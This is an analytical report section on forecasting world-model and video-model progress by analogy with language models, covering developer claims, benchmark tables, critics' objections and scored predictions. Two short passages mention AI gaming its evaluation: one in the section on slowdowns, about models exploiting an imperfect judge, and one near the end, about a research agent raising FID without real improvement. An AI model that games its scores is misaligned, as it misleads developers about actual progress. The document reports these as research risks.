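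## How far can the language-model comparison be trusted as a forecast?

The comparison with language models gives some reason to expect that world models will keep improving, but it is a poor guide to timing. Developers who use it have likened video and world models to language models ranging from GPT-1 (2018) to GPT-3.5 (2022). Most forecasts about generated video and games that name a date are not yet due.

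### Which GPT have they reached?

In 2024 Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, two of Sora's developers, called the model "the GPT-1 of video", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video"*. Language models had become coherent as they grew, and the two developers expected larger video models to improve similarly at physics and at cause and effect. After Sora 2 appeared in September 2025, Peebles told Sequoia Capital that it was more like GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. He meant the comparison to cover wide use as well as quality. He said a video model would need "a GPT-4 breakthrough" before scientists could run experiments inside it.

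In *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here*, Cameron (2026) compared Odyssey-2 Pro to a much earlier language model, GPT-2. His startup, Odyssey, opened this world model to outside developers that January. He meant that developers could now find out what the technology was good for, as they had with GPT-2 and OpenAI's developer service, though that service opened in 2020 with GPT-3. Three months later, *Introducing Odyssey-2 Max* (Cameron, 2026) presented a model trained with ten times the compute and still compared it to GPT-2.

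| System | Date | Language model named | Its date | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | February 2024 | GPT-1 | June 2018 | 5.7 |
| Sora 2 | September 2025 | GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT | November 2022 | 2.8 |
| Odyssey-2 Pro | January 2026 | GPT-2 | February 2019 | 6.9 |
| Odyssey-2 Max | April 2026 | GPT-2 | February 2019 | 7.2 |

Sora generates clips and Odyssey's models respond to actions, so both companies could be right. Members of the Genie team gave another date, 2021. But none of these comparisons is a reliable timetable. Taken literally, OpenAI's comparison would mean that video models made 53 months of language-model progress in 19 months. GPT-4 came less than four months after ChatGPT, so at video's faster pace, a video equivalent of GPT-4 should have arrived before the end of 2025. But OpenAI closed Sora in spring 2026, and nobody seems to use a video model in place of a laboratory.

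### What supporters expect from scale

Cameron argues that simple prediction gave language models surprisingly general abilities, and he sees no reason it should not do the same for world models. Odyssey's own scores give this some support. Max has about three times as many parameters as Pro. VBench 2 and PAI-Bench test generated video, and higher scores are better.

| | Odyssey-2 | Odyssey-2 Pro | Odyssey-2 Max |
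|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, VBench 2 | 48.58 | 49.67 | 58.52 |
| Physics, PAI-Bench | 89.50 | 91.67 | 93.02 |
| Subject consistency | 93.40 | 94.67 | 94.15 |
| Background consistency | 92.30 | 95.84 | 94.08 |
| Motion smoothness | 99.40 | 99.50 | 99.10 |

On VBench 2, the physics score rose nine points from Pro to Max, after rising only one point in the previous step. Cameron reports similar improvements in consistency and smoothness, but in his table all three scores for these qualities fell slightly from Pro to Max. Odyssey also used more data for Max, so the physics gain did not come from size and compute alone.

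Anastasis Germanidis, a co-founder of the video company Runway, says in *How world models became AI's next frontier* (The Deep View, 2026) that a good world model depends above all on a good video generator. The SolarWM experiments support this view, since turning a video generator into a world model took little training compared with building the generator. If he is right, world models should improve about as fast as video generators do, after a short delay for the conversion. Peebles says that video is unlikely ever to run out. He thinks a model learns less from each bit of video than from each bit of text, but that there is far more video.

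### LeCun's objection to generating pixels

When OpenAI previewed Sora, Yann LeCun called modeling the world "for action by generating pixels" wasteful and "doomed to failure", as Futurism's *Sora Not Sorry* reported. In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble that we can predict that a pen balanced on a hand will fall, but not the exact direction or the color of every pixel on the way down. He argues that training a model to predict those details forces it to attempt the impossible. A language model has an easier task because it chooses from a finite list of tokens and can give each one a probability. LeCun says he spent ten years failing to make pixel prediction work before he turned to predicting summaries.

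LeCun's objection is weaker against diffusion models than against networks that output a single best guess. Such a network averages all the ways the pen could fall and produces a blur. A diffusion model can generate one sharp, plausible fall, then a different one if it starts from different noise. Eighteen months after his post, Genie 3 was generating convincing worlds for minutes at a time.

But LeCun was writing about models for choosing actions, where it matters whether the predicted fall matches the real one. The evidence on those models favors him more. In one robot test, a world model showed the gripper lifting a piece of fruit that the real gripper had missed.

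Wayve's GAIA-1 predicted driving video token by token, and its loss followed a power law. It is a counterexample to the claim, made by a speaker from Meta in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, that the techniques behind language models do not apply to video prediction.

LeCun's clearest dated forecast is about AI in general and doesn't address how good generated worlds will be. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said in April 2026 that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were "on a good path" to human-level intelligence. He therefore does not expect human-level AI before 2031. Like the developers he criticizes, LeCun has money at stake, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build the alternative.

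### Will scale bring a lasting memory?

Some researchers expect generated video to keep improving but doubt that scale alone will give the models lasting memory. Siqiao Huang, who blogs as knightnemo, wrote soon after Genie 3 appeared that more data would not fully solve the memory problem, and that models would probably need a stored internal state or a way to look up past views. Huang does expect more data to make the physics accurate.

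Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that updating a model's understanding from a live stream is "a big open problem" (*The next AI revolution could start with world models*). She expects a more explicit model of the world to supply the memory that language models lack. Microsoft has tried something similar with a system that imitates three simple games, including Pong and Pac-Man. The system keeps a map outside the network, reads it before drawing each frame, and updates it afterwards.

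Genie 4 still drifts, which fits these doubts, although Google has not published a measure of its memory. If the doubters are right, memory is the part of world models most likely to improve the way language models are popularly thought to have improved, slowly until a new method arrives.

### Scoring the dated forecasts

Tom's Hardware's *RTX off, AI on* reports that in March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected fully AI-generated games within five to ten years, or between 2029 and 2034. He reasoned that a technology rarely takes more than a decade to mature once it becomes practical.

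Elon Musk set a much earlier deadline when he promised in October 2025 that his company xAI would release "a great AI-generated game" before the end of 2026, as Video Games Chronicle's *Elon Musk says his xAI company will release a ‘great AI-generated game’* (2025) reports. With less than four weeks left, there seem to be no reports of a release. In June, traders put the chance of xAI releasing any video game by the deadline at 25%, according to Solflare's *Will xAI release a video game before 2027?*. An ordinary browser game would count, so Musk was even less likely to keep his actual promise.

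In Manifold's *Will a video game with AI-rendered graphics get 1 million downloads*, people bet play money on whether this would happen by 2026. Games that only use AI to improve ordinary graphics did not count. The deadline has passed, and no game appears to have qualified.

One user offered to bet on "yes" at 25%, but a single order can't be scored as the traders' collective forecast. The outcome depended on marketing as well as technology.

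In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022) gave a median date of June 2029 for such a film reaching #1 on a popular streaming service. They gave a 25% chance that it would happen before late January 2027 and a 25% chance that it would take until at least July 2038.

Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) allows a more useful comparison, because one forecaster predicted progress in several abilities at once. In January 2026 the forecaster chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. By August 13, AI had met the easier mathematics goal by solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had also settled more than a dozen open questions, which met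 the harder goal at least "in spirit".

AI had met neither video goal. The easier one was to make a four-minute film with two characters and a plot from a one-paragraph prompt, which seemed likely by December. Video was therefore roughly on schedule, while mathematics was well ahead. One likely reason is that a program can check a proof but not whether a film makes sense.

### How much do the past cases prove?

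The argument from past modalities is that progress in language, image and speech models slowed in each case until a new method restored it, and that world models will follow the same pattern. Image models fit this pattern best. Speech models improved slowly from the start, progress in language models was already recovering before the first reasoning model appeared, and improvement in video quality has not clearly slowed.

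Even if three cases fit perfectly, they would be weak evidence. The rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will fit as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of past cases that fit and n is the total. This estimate is 50% with no past cases and rises to 80% when three out of three fit.

That estimate assumes that the cases are independent and that nobody chose them because they fit. But OpenAI and Google worked on nearly all of these kinds of model, using transformers, diffusion and similar chips. The image and speech recoveries also both came from progress in language models. If all three cases count as one, the estimate falls to 67%. If they are independent but people have forgotten two modalities that stalled, it falls to 57%.

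The shared causes also give the argument some support, because whatever improved image and speech models may improve world models too. Genie 4 already relies on Gemini for planning. These causes are a better reason for optimism than the number of past recoveries, because they could produce another one.

### Promising previews that improved slowly

Self-driving cars are the clearest counterexample. Google began its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to such cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of the project, opened driverless rides to the public in one part of Arizona in 2020. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), LeCun pointed out in mid-2026 that no car had yet reached level five, the ability to drive anywhere a person can.

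Driving differs from generating pictures because a rare mistake can kill someone. Rare mistakes matter little in a world model used for entertainment but a great deal in one that trains cars or robots. Germanidis told The Deep View that the vast majority of driving footage shows no accident, although these models most need to perform well in dangerous moments.

World models can also serve as a counterexample. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a program inside an imitation of DOOM in 2018, and a convincing playable version took more than six years to arrive. Dating the early preview to the first Genie, in February 2024, makes progress look much faster, so anyone who picks the preview in hindsight can make the wait look short. The same choice affects the other histories. Image generation, for example, looks fast when measured from DALL-E in 2021 and slow when measured from the blurry faces of 2014.

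### What could make world models slower

Recordings of actions are scarce, world models must generate each frame in a few hundredths of a second, and developers have no agreed way to check automatically whether a generated world is correct.

Actions also lack a common format. Text models all use tokens, but a steering angle is not a usable command for a robot arm. For this reason, knightnemo expects that a general world model for many kinds of robot will need further breakthroughs. The shortage of action data may be easing, however. According to Gamble, the robotics company Generalist trains on about 500,000 hours of recordings from devices that people wear during everyday tasks, roughly eight times all the action data in Cosmos 3.

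The lack of an automatic check may be the most important difference, because reasoning models improved so quickly by trying problems whose answers a program could mark. A generated street has no correct version to compare it with, since no camera recorded what would have happened if the player had turned left. A game engine can supply one for its own game, but a strict comparison would fail almost every rollout, including those from GameNGen's playable imitation of DOOM. A useful check would have to ignore harmless differences, such as slightly faster movement, and still detect that a door had vanished.

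Vision-language models can judge outputs, but a model trained to score well with an imperfect judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Developers of image models face a similar problem with human voters, who seem to favor attractive faces.

World models also compete with language models for money and processors, as Sora's closure showed. The Deep View lists recent funding rounds totaling about $3.5 billion for five world-model startups, and puts the money raised by OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $330 billion. The first figure leaves out earlier rounds and what Google and Nvidia spend internally, so the real gap is smaller.

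### What could make them faster

World-model developers can start with existing methods and trained models, whereas language-model developers had to discover how to scale transformers and how to split compute between model size and data. LingBot-World and Cosmos 3 both started from existing models, and methods for generating pictures in a few steps came from image research.

Some of the rapid progress since 2024 came from building on existing video generators, so the recent pace is a doubtful guide to the future. A team gains a great deal the first time it starts from a good video generator. After that, it gains only as fast as video generators improve, unless it finds methods of its own.

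### Could AI-run research shorten the wait?

If a slowdown lasts until someone finds a new method, AI systems that do research could shorten it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this work in *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. By this measure, AI's efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

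How much time AI could save depends on how much of the wait consists of experiments that it can speed up. Suppose they take up a share f of the wait and become s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before:

new wait = old wait × (1 − f + f/s)

As an illustration, if experiments took up half the wait, doubling their speed would shorten the wait by 25%, and making them 40 times as fast would shorten it by only 49%. Other work, such as collecting footage and training large models, would take up nearly all the remaining time.

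Neither the proofs nor METR's test shows how often AI comes up with a method as important as the transformer, or whether a method it finds in small experiments will work in a large model. World models also lack a reliable score for a research agent to optimize. An agent told to improve a world model's FID might make the pictures sharper without improving the model's memory.

AI could help fill that gap. Coding agents can write small simulated worlds that record every action and hidden fact, which would give developers training data and a way to check the results. But these worlds would cover only what someone knows how to simulate. To learn how a wet sponge gives way under a particular hand, a model would still need recordings of people or robots squeezing one.
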